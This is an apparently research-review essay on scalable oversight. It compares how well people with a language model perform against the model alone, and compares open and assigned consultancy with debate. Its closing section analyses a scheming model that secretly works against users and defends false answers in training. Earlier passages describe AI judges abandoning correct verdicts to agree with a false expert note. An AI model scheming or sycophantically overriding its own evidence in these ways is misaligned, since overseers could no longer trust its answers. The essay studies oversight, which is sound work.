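To find out which explanation is right, we would need each participant's answer to a question both before and after the conversation. If participants who start with no idea end up with the right answer more often than chance, even when the model gives a wrong one, the conversation has helped them correct the model's error. The 2022 experiment can't show this, because its assisted and unaided questions were different. Recchia and colleagues did record initial answers in their experiments.

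### How much is the person's knowledge worth?

Under the assumptions above, selective deference beats the model alone by *k* × (1 − *m*), the share of questions that the person knows and the model gets wrong. In the MMLU example, that is 0.43 × 0.428, or about 18 points. If the same person works with a model that is right 95% of the time, she adds 0.43 × 0.05, or about 2 points.

That drop is partly because no method can add more than five points to a score of 95%. If errors are unrelated, selective deference still removes 43% of the model's mistakes, however good the model is. But a strong model's remaining mistakes are unlikely to be spread evenly, and most will be on questions that the person can't answer either.

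A model's overall accuracy is therefore a poor guide to what a person can add. If a model gets only 65% of the questions right, but these include all of the 43% that the person knows, she adds nothing and the pair also scores 65%. Recchia and colleagues argue that the advantage in the 2022 experiment might not last, because later models will probably have fewer gaps in their factual knowledge.

People may contribute more than facts. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, they were relatively good at noticing manipulation and everyday signs of fraud, while the model was better at spotting technical threats and sabotage hidden in routine work. Shi and colleagues found that a chooser who always picked the better of two answers would do better with a model and human raters (78 to 79%) than with Sonnet and Google's Gemini (75%), because the two models' errors overlapped more.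 But they deliberately picked tasks on which models score below 70%, and left out datasets where models were already close to perfect.

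## Does the gain survive when participants know little about the subject?

Selective deference adds little when the person knows hardly any of the answers, so Recchia and colleagues ran two experiments on questions that most people could only guess at. In the first, people who chatted with a model did much better than they had unaided, but worse than if they had copied the model's answers. In the second, people read a model's answer and researched it online for about 20 minutes, but didn't beat the model either.

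### Law, medicine and Lojban

For the chat experiment, the researchers recruited 192 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Each person answered four questions, one on contract law, one on evidence law, one on medicine and one on Lojban, an invented language with a formal grammar. For the Lojban question, participants had to tell a grammatical sentence from a scrambled version of it. Every question had two options, so a guess was right half the time.

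OpenAI's GPT-3.5 both supplied the direct answers and chatted with participants. The researchers asked it each question beforehand, then gave every participant three questions it had answered correctly and one it had got wrong. Copying the direct answers would therefore have scored 75%.

Participants first gave their best guess and estimated how likely it was to be right. Then they questioned the model, without web access, for a median of about seven minutes per question. Their instructions included questioning techniques from the 2022 experiment and a note that the model was right most of the time but not always.

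Participants still improved on their unaided work, with accuracy rising from 55% before the conversation to 71% after it. However, they no longer outperformed the model, which scored 75% on its own, and this shortfall is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.007).

These participants had little room to improve on the model. Guessing between two options is right half the time, so an unaided score of 55% means that they knew about 10% of the answers, compared with 43% on MMLU in 2022. By the formula for selective deference, someone who recognised which answers they knew and copied the model on the rest would have scored 77.5%, only two and a half points more than the model's 75%.

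They were also poor at recognising what they knew. When participants said they were doing more than guessing, their first answers were right only 60% of the time. If such a person's errors are unrelated to those of a model that is right 75% of the time, she will be right in only a third of their disagreements, so keeping her own answer will usually be a mistake.

Participants introduced more errors than they corrected. Of their 768 answers, 192 were to questions the model had got wrong. They got 72 of those right, which is worse than flipping a coin. Their overall score of 71% means they also gave about 100 wrong answers to questions the model had answered correctly.

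Some of those 100 may not have been the participants' fault. The 75% comes from answers that the researchers recorded in advance, and GPT-3.5 didn't always give the same answer in conversation. A participant who trusted the model completely could still have lost a point if its answer changed from right to wrong.

The 2022 participants also had far more time to learn how their model behaved. This probably explains little of the difference, since practice barely raised their accuracy. But the model, the questions and the recruitment method also differed, so the experiment can't show that the participants' lack of knowledge was the only reason for the difference. It does show that talking with a model doesn't reliably make people more accurate than the model alone.

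### Arguments for both answers

Before their conversations, a randomly chosen half of the participants read a very short debate in which the model argued once for each option. Their final answers were right 73% of the time, against 69% for the other participants. This difference was small enough to be chance, so it doesn't show that the arguments helped, even though only the lower score was significantly below the model's 75%.

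The arguments made people more sceptical. After the conversation, the odds participants gave the model's direct answer had typically risen about fivefold among those who had not seen the arguments and about threefold among those who had. On the questions the model had got wrong, people who had read both arguments were also right more often (p < 0.001), though the researchers had not planned this comparison.

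People who had read the arguments got a worse Brier score, a measure that penalises confidence in wrong answers and doubt about right ones. Their scepticism hurt their scores because the model was usually right. If the model had been wrong half the time, the same scepticism might have improved their scores.

Rahman et al. (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, also found that debate can help people who start out wrong. Sceptical judges who had misjudged claims about COVID-19 and climate change became 4.7% more accurate. The two suggested answers in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* did not significantly help people where the model was wrong, perhaps because both answers could be wrong. When a question has only two options, arguing for both ensures that one argument supports the correct answer, but someone overseeing a model on an open question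 has no such guarantee.

### How people caught the model's mistakes

The researchers read all 72 conversations in which a participant answered correctly although the model's direct answer was wrong. In 40 of them, the participant had drawn contradictory statements out of the model, worked out the answer by combining what they learned from different questions, or both. These 40 conversations are the best examples in either experiment of people evaluating a model on subjects they knew little about.

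The other 32 were less impressive. In 20, the model supported the correct answer during the chat and didn't openly contradict itself later, so the participant only had to believe the model. Six participants got no useful information, and four seem to have entered the opposite of what they meant. One already knew the answer, and one broke the rules by consulting an outside source.

On about a fifth of the questions the model had got wrong, people caught the mistake by questioning the model. The true share may be lower, because the researchers picked these conversations for their outcome. A contradiction doesn't show which answer is right, but with two options a participant can switch to the other and will sometimes be right by luck. Participants may have found contradictions just as often when the model's direct answer was correct, and switched away from it. We would need to count those cases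 too to know how useful contradictions are.

Bowman and colleagues had suggested automating some of their participants' techniques for questioning a model, and this experiment tested a version of that. The researchers gave GPT-3.5 a transcript from each participant and told it to imitate that person's strategy on 72 new questions, on which it normally scored 75%. They had promised half of the participants a £6 bonus if this raised the model's accuracy by ten points. Nobody earned the bonus, and knowing about it did not significantly affect how well participants did.

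One participant came very close, with 84.9%. That person's conversations were unusually long, and the researchers suspect that imitating them simply gave the model more steps to reconsider its answer. If so, the improvement came from letting the model think longer, which requires no special skill in judging what it says.

### Twenty minutes of web research

Recchia and colleagues treat the chat experiment as preliminary. Its participants had little time and nothing to check the model against, and the model kept changing its answers. The main experiment fixed all three problems but gave up live conversation to do so.

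The 106 participants were freelancers in the UK who had already completed a small version of the task. Over several weeks, each answered 48 two-option questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban. In one question, they had to choose the better Lojban translation of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry." The two options differed only in the verb, which meant weeping in one and crying out in the other. The researchers had reworded the law and surgery questions so that a search wouldn't find the originals.

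Participants first gave a probability for each option. They then read GPT-4's answer and reasoning and gave their probabilities again. This is a form of open consultancy, in which a model argues for an answer it chooses itself. GPT-4 was right on 36 of the 48 questions, but participants again knew only that it was right most of the time. After searching the web for about 20 minutes without any AI system, they gave their final probabilities.

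About half of them also received six research questions written by GPT-4 to help them check its answer. For the translation above, GPT-4 suggested looking up the exact meaning of each verb. A separate group of ten did their research without seeing anything from the model.

| What people had | Average accuracy | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's answer and web search | 74% | 4 points |
| GPT-4's answer, its research questions and web search | 73% | 6 points |
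| Web search only (ten people) | 73% | 12 points |
| GPT-4's answer, copied without checking | 75% | none |

Each participant did about 16 hours of research, at 20 minutes per question, but on average they were no more accurate than if they had simply copied the model's answers. The web did contain useful information, since people started out barely better than chance and those who only searched the web reached 73%. But when people had both the model's answer and the web, they did no better than with either one alone.

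This may be because reading the model's answer pulled weak and strong researchers towards the same score. Most people who saw GPT-4's answer and had no research questions finished within about two questions of their group's average, and that average was almost exactly what they would have scored by copying the model. The scores of people who worked alone varied much more. Two of them got about 90% and 88% right, more than any of the 106 participants who had seen the model's answers, while another two got 50% and 58%.

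That group had only ten people, and their scores varied so much that the true average could easily be nine points higher or lower than 73%. The researchers also didn't assign people to the group at random. These results therefore don't show whether seeing the model's answer helps or harms the average person.

The research questions didn't help. In the first wave of 67 participants, they slightly lowered accuracy, to 72% compared with 74% without them. The difference disappeared in a second wave of 39 people, who earned a bonus for each correct answer and could stop early if they felt sure. The bonus may have made everyone more careful, or the second wave may have been too small to show the effect.

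One reason is that many of the research questions GPT-4 suggested weren't very good. For the 12 questions GPT-4 got wrong, experts judged that 39% of its suggestions would lead a non-expert towards the correct answer, and 55% of those it had marked as high priority. The suggestions also made participants move less towards GPT-4's answer when it was right, but no less when it was wrong.

Some participants had relevant experience: of all 116, including those who only searched the web, 16 had worked or trained in medicine and ten in law. Neither background significantly predicted how well people did, but the analysis combined all four subjects, so a doctor's advantage on the 12 surgery questions could easily have been hidden by results on the other 36.

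The researchers also trained GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, to imitate the two top scorers, using 72 records of their web research. It then wrote similar records for 362 other questions, but its answers were no better than when the researchers asked it directly.

### Growing surer of a wrong answer

On average, doing research made people more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favour information that supports an existing belief, in this case that the model was probably right.

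Participants' explanations fit this account. Many took finding nothing against the model's answer as evidence for it. One, who followed all the suggested research questions and found nothing that specifically disputed GPT-4, wrote, "The only conclusion I could come to was that AI was correct." Another followed the suggestions to see whether each result agreed with the model, and each one did. A third didn't understand the legal material well enough to decide and went with the model because it was usually right.

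This reasoning makes some sense. If a good search would often expose a mistake, finding none should make you more confident, even though the answer will sometimes still be wrong. But someone who weighs evidence correctly should, on average, lose confidence in wrong answers, because evidence favours the truth more often than it favours a falsehood. These participants gained confidence in wrong answers, perhaps because they overestimated how likely they were to find a mistake in a field they didn't know.

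Another explanation involves less bias. GPT-4 had answered all 12 questions wrong, and it learned from the web. If the web pages on those topics are confusing or misleading, they could mislead a careful human reader in the same way. To separate the two explanations, researchers could show participants either a right or a wrong answer to the same question, chosen at random, and then compare what the participants conclude from their own research.

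Participants moved towards GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong, though less than when it was right. Research also roughly doubled the odds they gave to the correct answer, but this could happen without successful checking. Anyone who grows more confident in a source that is right three quarters of the time will, on average, grow more confident in the truth.

Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) ran a cleaner comparison on AI judges in *Grounded but Not Immune*. Language models judged whether an AI agent had completed a task, and had tools to check, such as access to the database the agent had worked on. Each judge assessed the same work with and without a false note saying that a domain expert had already reached the opposite verdict to the judge's own. The note overturned up to 40% of a judge's correct verdicts.

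In 67 to 75% of the cases where the two Claude models acting as judges gave in to the note, they had investigated and reached the correct conclusion, then overrode it to agree with the supposed expert. Better access to evidence wouldn't have prevented this. Many of the human participants, by contrast, never found or understood the evidence that would have shown the model was wrong.

Automation bias is a related risk for anyone overseeing a machine. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, defines it as accepting automated recommendations while disregarding information that contradicts them, and traces the idea to aviation research. The review describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of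 the next 40 were wrong.

When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. Experience made the drop smaller, but even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of these mammograms wrong. Finding judges who know the subject would therefore reduce the problem that Recchia and colleagues describe, but not remove it.

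### Showing the evidence without the verdict

If seeing the model's answer biases people, one remedy is to show them what the model found but not its conclusion. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues tested this at Google DeepMind in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025). Their participants checked the factual accuracy of single sentences from AI-written responses, with help from a model that searched the web, picked out quotations, reasoned about them and gave a verdict.

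The researchers kept the model's verdicts on sentences where its confidence was high, and gave people the 280 sentences, out of 1,918, where it was lowest. On those 280, the model alone was right 60.5% of the time, and a majority vote of unaided people was right 71.3% of the time. Showing people the model's verdict, explanation and confidence led them to rely on it too much. Showing them only the search results and quotations helped when the model was right and did no harm when it was wrong. With this kind of help on the low-confidence sentences, overall accuracy reached 91.3%, compared with 87.7% for the model alone.

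These participants weren't experts in fact-checking, so people without special knowledge can sometimes improve on a stronger model. But their task was easier to check than a contract law question, because anyone can compare a claim with a quotation that confirms or contradicts it. A contract law question requires the reader to find the right rule and apply it to an unfamiliar case, and a quotation may not help much with that. The benefit also faded as people improved with practice, until even the evidence stopped helping and the versions that pushed people towards a verdict became harmful.

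People can also check legal work when it is split into small enough pieces. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people reviewed cases one legal requirement at a time. Without help they did worse than the AI on every requirement, but with its recommendations they did better than the AI on most of them. They also caught most of its mistakes, although they still sometimes relied on it too much. People who are less accurate than a model overall can still correct it if they can recognise the particular mistakes it makes.

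It isn't always possible to hide the model's verdict. Recchia and colleagues point out that overseers will often know it or be able to guess it. Their example is a person who must judge whether a powerful model is telling the truth when it claims to be aligned with human values. She knows the claim before she begins, and she may already be inclined to believe it because the model is so often right about other things.

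## Do ordinary users get from a conversation what the model knows?

A user can go wrong by believing a model when it is wrong. She can also come away without the right answer even though the model is able to give it. She may leave out a fact the model needs, so that it never gives the right answer, or she may choose something else after it does.

Scepticism helps with the first failure but can make the second worse. The second failure also matters for oversight. Bowman and colleagues thought developers could train a model on the answers people reach with its help. But if those answers are worse than the model's own, the training would make the model worse.

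Two large studies have measured how much of a model's knowledge is lost in conversation with ordinary users. Both teams ran what amounts to the chat baseline and compared it with scores for the model alone and for people without the model, though neither team was studying oversight.

### Exam questions turned into conversations

*ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) took 396 questions from MMLU, the exam collection that Bowman's team had used. The questions covered three levels of mathematics, conceptual physics and moral scenarios. In the main study, 650 people in the US, recruited through Prolific, each answered three questions alone and nine with a chatbot, either OpenAI's GPT-4o or Meta's weaker Llama-3.1-8b.

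Participants had to send at least one message per question, but nobody told them what to ask. They couldn't copy and paste the question, because the researchers wanted them to behave like people with a question in mind. The researchers randomly assigned some participants to try each question themselves before opening the chat and others to go straight to the chatbot. To measure the model alone, the researchers pasted in the question and its four options, did not restrict how it answered, and repeated this 50 times.

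The table gives the percentage of right answers, using the people who went straight to the chatbot. (Those who tried the question first scored within six points of them in every subject.)

| Subject | Unaided | With GPT-4o | GPT-4o alone | Unaided | With Llama | Llama alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary mathematics | 78 | 92 | 99 | 81 | 86 | 88 |
| High school mathematics | 41 | 70 | 85 | 45 | 62 | 64 |
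| College mathematics | 28 | 52 | 73 | 40 | 46 | 41 |
| Conceptual physics | 55 | 84 | 97 | 46 | 67 | 62 |
| Moral scenarios | 73 | 79 | 72 | 79 | 72 | 49 |

GPT-4o raised people's scores in mathematics and physics by 14 to 29 points, but they still scored 7 to 21 points below GPT-4o alone. People using Llama did about as well as Llama alone in these subjects. On moral scenarios they beat Llama by 23 points, but this is not clear evidence of successful oversight, because people without any chatbot scored 79%. People working with a model did not do significantly better than both people alone and the model alone in any of the ten combinations of subject and model, unlike the human-model pairs in 2022.

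People scored 84% on the physics questions. By the formula for selective deference, they would have scored 98% if they had kept the answers they knew and copied GPT-4o's answers to the rest.

Averaged equally across the five subjects, GPT-4o alone got 85% right and people using it got 75%. The 2022 participants also averaged 75% on MMLU, with a much weaker model. The comparison is rough, because the 2022 questions came from all 57 subjects, while the five subjects here lean heavily on mathematics. Still, people's unaided scores were about the same in both studies, and people using GPT-4o scored no higher than those using the weaker model, despite GPT-4o's greater knowledge.

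The way researchers test the model alone can hide how much of its knowledge users fail to get. When Chang and colleagues made GPT-4o reply with a single letter, its score on high school mathematics dropped from 85% to about 50%. Compared with the lower score, people who scored 70% with its help would seem to have beaten it easily. Bowman's simplest measure of the model alone had the same weakness, but his team's participants also outscored the model on the better measures.

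### Does the model's score predict the pair's?

Ordinary users are not very good at getting what the model knows from a conversation. Across subjects and models, the model's accuracy alone differed from that of the user and model together by an average of 10 percentage points when the model could answer freely, and by 21 points when it had to reply with a letter.

Predictions for single questions were worse. The correlation between the model's accuracy on a question and the accuracy of people using it was about 0.45. Chang and colleagues calculate that it would have been around 0.9 if putting a user in between had made no difference. Adding people's unaided accuracy to the prediction raised the correlation to 0.63 at most. So knowing how well the model and people each do on a question alone isn't enough to predict with much confidence how well they will do together.

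Differences between models also shrank when people used them. GPT-4o outscored Llama by 25 points when the two worked alone, but people using GPT-4o outscored people using Llama by nine points, or by five if they had tried the question first.

### How right answers got lost

The researchers looked at more than 300 conversations in which the user got the question wrong even though GPT-4o, by itself, had answered it correctly all 50 times. GPT-4o had given the user the right answer in only 36% of these conversations, so most of the errors did not come from ignoring good advice. It gave no clear answer in 43% and a wrong one in 21%.

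The trouble often began with the first message. In 69% of these conversations the user opened with something other than a close rewording of the exam question, typically a related question that was ambiguous or lacked something essential to the problem. (GPT-4o itself sorted the conversations into these categories, so the percentages are approximate.)

The ban on pasting must have caused some of the loss in ChatBench. An overseer who has the question in writing can paste it in, as the 2022 participants sometimes did. The loss is more relevant to an overseer who has to describe a problem in her own words, such as a dispute with a landlord or a program that keeps crashing.

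Wording a question differently can also help a model answer it correctly. Users sometimes got questions right that the model alone almost always got wrong. In nearly half of those conversations, the model had given the user the right answer. In the rest, users reached the right answer without getting it from the model, and they corrected Llama this way more often than GPT-4o.

People who answered a question before talking with the chatbot went on to correct 54% of their wrong answers and change 10% of their right answers to wrong ones. In a pilot on the mathematics questions, 63 of the 66 corrected answers matched the chatbot's answer. This is consistent with people gaining mostly by adopting the model's answers, though some may have checked the reasoning first.

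### Medical scenarios

A person who asks a language model about a headache has to decide which facts are worth mentioning, whereas an exam question already contains everything needed to answer it. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested this with 1,298 adults in the UK in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*.

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about common conditions, each with a short medical history and some irrelevant detail. Participants had to choose one of five levels of care, from self-care at home to calling an ambulance, and name the conditions behind their choice. Four other doctors, who hadn't seen the intended answers, listed the relevant conditions. The researchers randomly assigned participants to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ (a Cohere model that searches the web before replying) or a control group. People in the control group could use whatever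 they normally would at home, mostly a search engine or the National Health Service website.

The models, when given the full text of a scenario, named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right level of care 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%. They did no better than the control group at choosing the level of care and worse at naming conditions, where the control group's odds of success were 1.76 times as high. If a person using a model had a one-in-three chance of naming a relevant condition, those odds would give a person in the control group a chance of about 47%.

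Unlike the ChatBench users, these people would have been better off without the model, at least for working out what was wrong. The researchers found losses at two points in the conversation.

| Share of cases with a relevant condition | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model names one, given the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model names one while talking with the user | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
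| User names one in the final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

Part of the drop from the first row to the second occurred because users left out information. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations closely and found that 16 began with only part of the necessary information. In seven of those, the user supplied more later. Models also do badly with incomplete information when no user is involved. Futurism's *Millions of Americans Are Talking to AI* describes a study in which 21 models failed more than 80% of the time on ambiguous symptoms, and 40% of the time on more straightforward cases that included examination findings and laboratory results.

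Small differences in wording also changed the advice. Two users described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar messages. According to Newsmax's *Study* (2026), a Reuters report, one wrote of the "worst headache ever" and the model correctly told that person to go to hospital. The other called the headache "terrible", and the model advised lying down in a dark room. It's hard to blame the second user, since a layperson could not have known from the reply that a different adjective would have changed it.

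The drop from the second row to the third happened after the model had mentioned a relevant condition. The models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, and 34.0% of the suggestions were right. Users named 1.33 conditions in their final answers, and 38.7% of those were right. Picking from the model's suggestions at random would have been right almost as often. These users could barely tell the model's good suggestions from its bad ones, which an overseer has to do.

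The fall from 95% to under 35% probably overstates how much knowledge users failed to get from the models. An answer counted as correct if any condition in it was on the doctors' list, and wrong guesses carried no penalty, so longer answers had an advantage. For the level of care, where everyone made a single choice, the gap between models and users was much smaller, and for Llama 3 it could have been due to chance.

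The researchers also replaced the human users with GPT-4o playing a patient who had no medical knowledge. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time. This was far below the models' rate when given the full text, so some of the loss comes from the conversation itself. It was also far above the rate for human users, and the simulated results poorly predicted which scenarios people would find hard.

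A few users handled the models well. One held back some information and later used it to test the conditions the model had suggested, and others steered a conversation away from a mistake. Two other users seem to have decided on a much weaker basis, one of them because "the AI seemed pretty confident".

The scenarios were invented to avoid putting anyone at risk. Ethan Goh, who leads an AI evaluation group at Stanford University, points out in CNA's *Health advice from AI chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* that people might talk differently about their own health. A real patient could answer questions that a participant reading a one-page case could not, but would also be more worried.

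### Practised participants and casual ones

These users did much worse relative to their models than the 2022 participants did relative to theirs, and the studies differ in several ways that could explain the gap.

| | Bowman and colleagues, MMLU | Chang and colleagues | Bean and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 4 in the analysis | 650 | 1,298 |
| Assisted tasks per person | 100 | 9 | up to 2 |
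| Help with questioning the model | suggested techniques, and the right answer after each question | none | none |
| Pay | at least $20 an hour, no bonus | $5 for about 25 minutes, plus $0.10 per right answer | £2.25 |
| Best average score of a model alone | 66% | 85% | 99% on conditions, 65% on level of care |

A lack of financial incentive is unlikely to explain the gap between what the model knows and what users learn from it. Chang and colleagues compared pilots with and without a bonus for right answers, and the bonus raised scores by about three points. Lack of practice doesn't seem decisive either, since practice helped little in 2022.

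Effort and coaching may matter more. The 2022 participants had long conversations and sent the researchers pages of notes. Someone with about two minutes per question has little time to use their techniques. But coaching can't fully explain the difference, because Recchia and colleagues passed on the same techniques to people on Prolific, who still did worse than their model.

The quality of the model probably explains much of the difference. Llama, which averaged 61% alone in ChatBench, is the closest match to the 2022 model, and its users kept up with it, while GPT-4o's users fell behind. On physics, GPT-4o made almost no errors for users to correct, but any misunderstanding could lead to a wrong answer on a question the model would have got right alone.

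The 2022 participants better represent overseers, since a company would presumably train its overseers and give them time. Participants in the later studies got neither, so those studies are a better guide to the feedback on a chatbot's answers from ordinary users, who are also untrained.

### Has the gap narrowed with newer models?

OpenAI told CNA that it has phased out the version of GPT-4o that Bean's team tested and that its current models are significantly better at answering health questions. It cited internal data on how often the models make mistakes. A model that makes fewer mistakes will help users who describe their problem fully, but the data doesn't cover what users leave out or what they conclude from the answers.

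In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices difficult biology problems and up to 13 hours to work on them, far more than earlier studies allowed. The models dated from mid-2025 and included OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Novices with access to the models could consult several and compare the replies. They got over 17% of the answers right, compared with about 5% for those who had only the internet.

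Assisted novices still scored lower than the best model alone. On LAB-Bench, a test of knowledge for biology research, the novices scored 42% and the best model scored 61%. On a molecular biology test, the scores were 25% and 49%. Of these novices, 83% tried to verify what the models told them. Zhang and colleagues found that people who deferred more to the models tended to score higher, and they suspect that some participants relied on the models too little.

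The one clear exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions, on which assisted novices got 28% right and the best model 21%. But a few participants had found questions from this test posted in full online, so the researchers stopped collecting data on it early. Only ten people worked on the written and multiple-choice tests, so none of the measured gaps, including this one, is very precise.

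*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) found that access to models did not help novices complete the main sequence of practical laboratory tasks, though so few people finished it, with or without a model, that the comparison is weak. One explanation the paper offers is that participants had difficulty drawing out the models' capabilities.

*Seeking Information with RAG-Assistants* (2026), by contrast, found that people working with an assistant that retrieves text before it answers did significantly better than the assistant alone. The models were small by current standards, and the two smallest gained more from having a user than the largest, which had 70 billion parameters. With a user, an 8-billion-parameter model did as well as the largest. In ChatBench, users also helped the weaker model more.

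None of these studies gave the same task to similar users with an older and a newer model, so none can show that the gap is closing. Bean's team plans to repeat its experiment over time. Records of ordinary use don't show whether the gap is closing either. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) reports no known public data on today's leading models comparable to WildChat, a large collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. The study instead had newer models respond to the WildChat users' messages, which can't show how those users would have replied.

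Developers could also try to close the gap by changing how the model runs the conversation. Bean and colleagues note that doctors interview patients because patients often don't know which symptoms matter. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) tested a similar approach in Google's health app. It compared a chatbot that had minimal instructions with two agents that took people through set steps before a doctor's appointment. Clinicians rated the agents' conversations as more comprehensive and better suited to each patient's health, and more of the agents' users felt prepared. The study didn't test whether those users had understood their condition correctly.

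## Which conversation with a single model is a fair baseline?

In the conversations described so far, nobody told the model which answer to defend. Researchers who study debate usually compare it with a conversation in which they assign the model an answer, which is wrong half the time. A judge who believes everything the model says does well in the first kind of conversation and no better than chance in the second. A new method can therefore look like an improvement or a step backwards depending on the baseline.

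### The versions in use

Bowman and colleagues studied free chat, in which the model is an assistant with no answer to defend. The instructions even suggested having the model play one of the characters in the story.

Assigned consultancy comes from *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), a New York University study. An expert, the consultant, argued to a judge for one of two answers, chosen at random. The questions were hard ones from the QuALITY reading test. The consultant had the story, but the judge saw only the consultant's arguments and short quotations that the software marked as genuine. She could ask questions for as many rounds as she liked, though more rounds slightly lowered her score, and then gave a probability for each answer. Some consultants were people and others were GPT-4.

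In open consultancy, the consultant chooses which answer to defend. Roger (2024) proposed this in the forum post *Open consultancy*, and Kenton, Siegel and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested a version of it in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024). Their paper describes the 2022 chat experiment as akin to open consultancy. The resemblance is loose, because a consultant has to argue for the answer it chose, while an assistant can change its answer or give the best arguments for all four options.

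Consultancy can also be interactive or static. In the interactive form used in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), a human judge questions the consultant. In the paper's static form, GPT-4-Turbo asks the questions and the human only reads the transcript. Recchia and colleagues left out the questions and gave people GPT-4's answer and reasoning to check on the web.

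The judge can also hear both sides without a debate. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, had a model write a case for each answer. In ensembled consultancy, the judge rates each case separately and the researchers average the two results. In double consultancy, the judge reads both cases together, and the only difference from debate is that neither advocate sees what the other wrote. Their judge, a version of GPT-4-Turbo, was right 68% of the time after reading one assigned case, 72% in ensembled consultancy and 75% in double consultancy, compared with 77% in debate.

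### How the choice changes the result

Suppose a model is right on 75% of a set of two-option questions. A judge who always agrees with it scores 75% under open consultancy and 50% under assigned consultancy. If a judge who watches a debate scores 70%, that is 20 points above assigned consultancy and five below open consultancy.

The baseline can also change which judge looks better. Let *m* be the share of questions the model gets right, *a* the share of right answers the judge accepts and *r* the share of wrong answers she rejects. Then:

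accuracy in open consultancy = *m* × *a* + (1 − *m*) × *r*

accuracy in assigned consultancy = 0.5 × *a* + 0.5 × *r*

| Judge (invented) | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected | Open consultancy, model right 75% of the time | Assigned consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always agrees | 100% | 0% | 75% | 50% |
| Trusting | 90% | 50% | 80% | 70% |
| Sceptical | 80% | 70% | 77.5% | 75% |

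The trusting judge does better than the sceptical judge under open consultancy, but worse under assigned consultancy. When a model is mostly right, wrongly rejecting its answers does more harm than missing its few mistakes.

The table assumes that judges are equally good at rejecting wrong answers whether the consultant chose them or was told to defend them. Kenton and colleagues found that their language-model judges were worse at rejecting those the consultant had chosen. They suspect this is because a consultant chooses wrong answers mainly on hard questions, whereas random assignment also makes it defend wrong answers to easy ones.

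Assigned consultancy is an especially easy baseline to beat when the judge usually agrees with the consultant. Before Arnesen and colleagues trained their judge, it agreed with the consultant 72% of the time. Because the consultant was right in only half of the sessions, the judge could have scored at most 78%, even by accepting every right answer. According to Arnesen and colleagues, Khan and colleagues' judge agreed with the strongest consultants more than 90% of the time, which limits its score to 60%. Arnesen and colleagues therefore trained their judge to expect the consultant to be right only half the time, which made consultancy harder for debate to beat.

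### Why assign a wrong answer?

Michael and colleagues designed assigned consultancy to simulate a worst case of RLHF, in which the model has learned to sound truthful without being truthful. Researchers can't put off testing until a model does this well, so they tell the consultant to argue for a false answer and see whether the judge is persuaded.

Julian Michael gave another reason in the comments under *Open consultancy*. If a model trained with RLHF is known to be right 90% of the time, a judge can score 90% by deferring to it "while not supervising it at all". She cannot do this when two debaters argue for opposite answers. Starting every method at 50/50 makes the scores comparable, because each then reflects how much the judge learned. Michael added that he would not use consultancy with a 50/50 split to answer questions in practice.

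Assigning sides at random also gives the judge more wrong answers to catch. A model that is right 90% of the time makes ten mistakes in 100 questions, too few to measure with any precision how well the judge catches them. Random assignment produces about 50 wrong answers.

The test is harder when the consultant is better at arguing for something false. The human consultants, most of whom came from the university's debate team, fooled judges 40% of the time when defending the wrong answer. GPT-4 was much worse at this. Judges were right 87% of the time when it defended a wrong answer, but only 74% of the time when it defended a right one. Michael and colleagues suggest that judges could catch GPT-4 in a clumsy lie but had no equally clear sign when it was honest. Resisting that version of GPT-4 is therefore weak evidence that a judge could resist a skilled advocate.

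Even researchers who use assigned consultancy have doubts about it. Kenton and colleagues call it a weak baseline because the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues argue that when debate beats assigned consultancy, this shows only that hearing both sides is better than hearing just the wrong side half the time. Researchers still use it, for example Rahman et al. in their study of COVID-19 claims.

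### Letting the model choose its side

Roger argues that open consultancy, where the model chooses which answer to defend, can work even if the model may be scheming, as long as developers train it to be as convincing as possible. A scheming model secretly works against its users while appearing to cooperate.

In each round of training, the model picks an answer and justifies it. A judge who knows less than the model then says how likely the answer is to be right, and that probability is the model's reward. After training, developers use whichever answer the model picks, so the judge affects the final answers only through training.

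Let *T* be the probability that the judge gives the true answer after hearing the best case for it, and *F* the probability that she gives the false answer after hearing the best case for the false one. If *T* is 80% and *F* is 60%, the model loses 20 points of reward by arguing for the false answer. Training therefore pushes even a scheming model towards the truth whenever *T* is greater than *F*. Roger points out that assigned consultancy needs the same condition, since the judge can beat chance only if true answers convince her more often than false ones.

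The two methods differ when *T* equals *F*. A scheming model that chooses its own side can then defend the false answer every time without losing any reward, while random assignment still leads to the right answer on half the questions. Roger replies that anyone who knew they were in this situation should toss a coin instead of asking a model.

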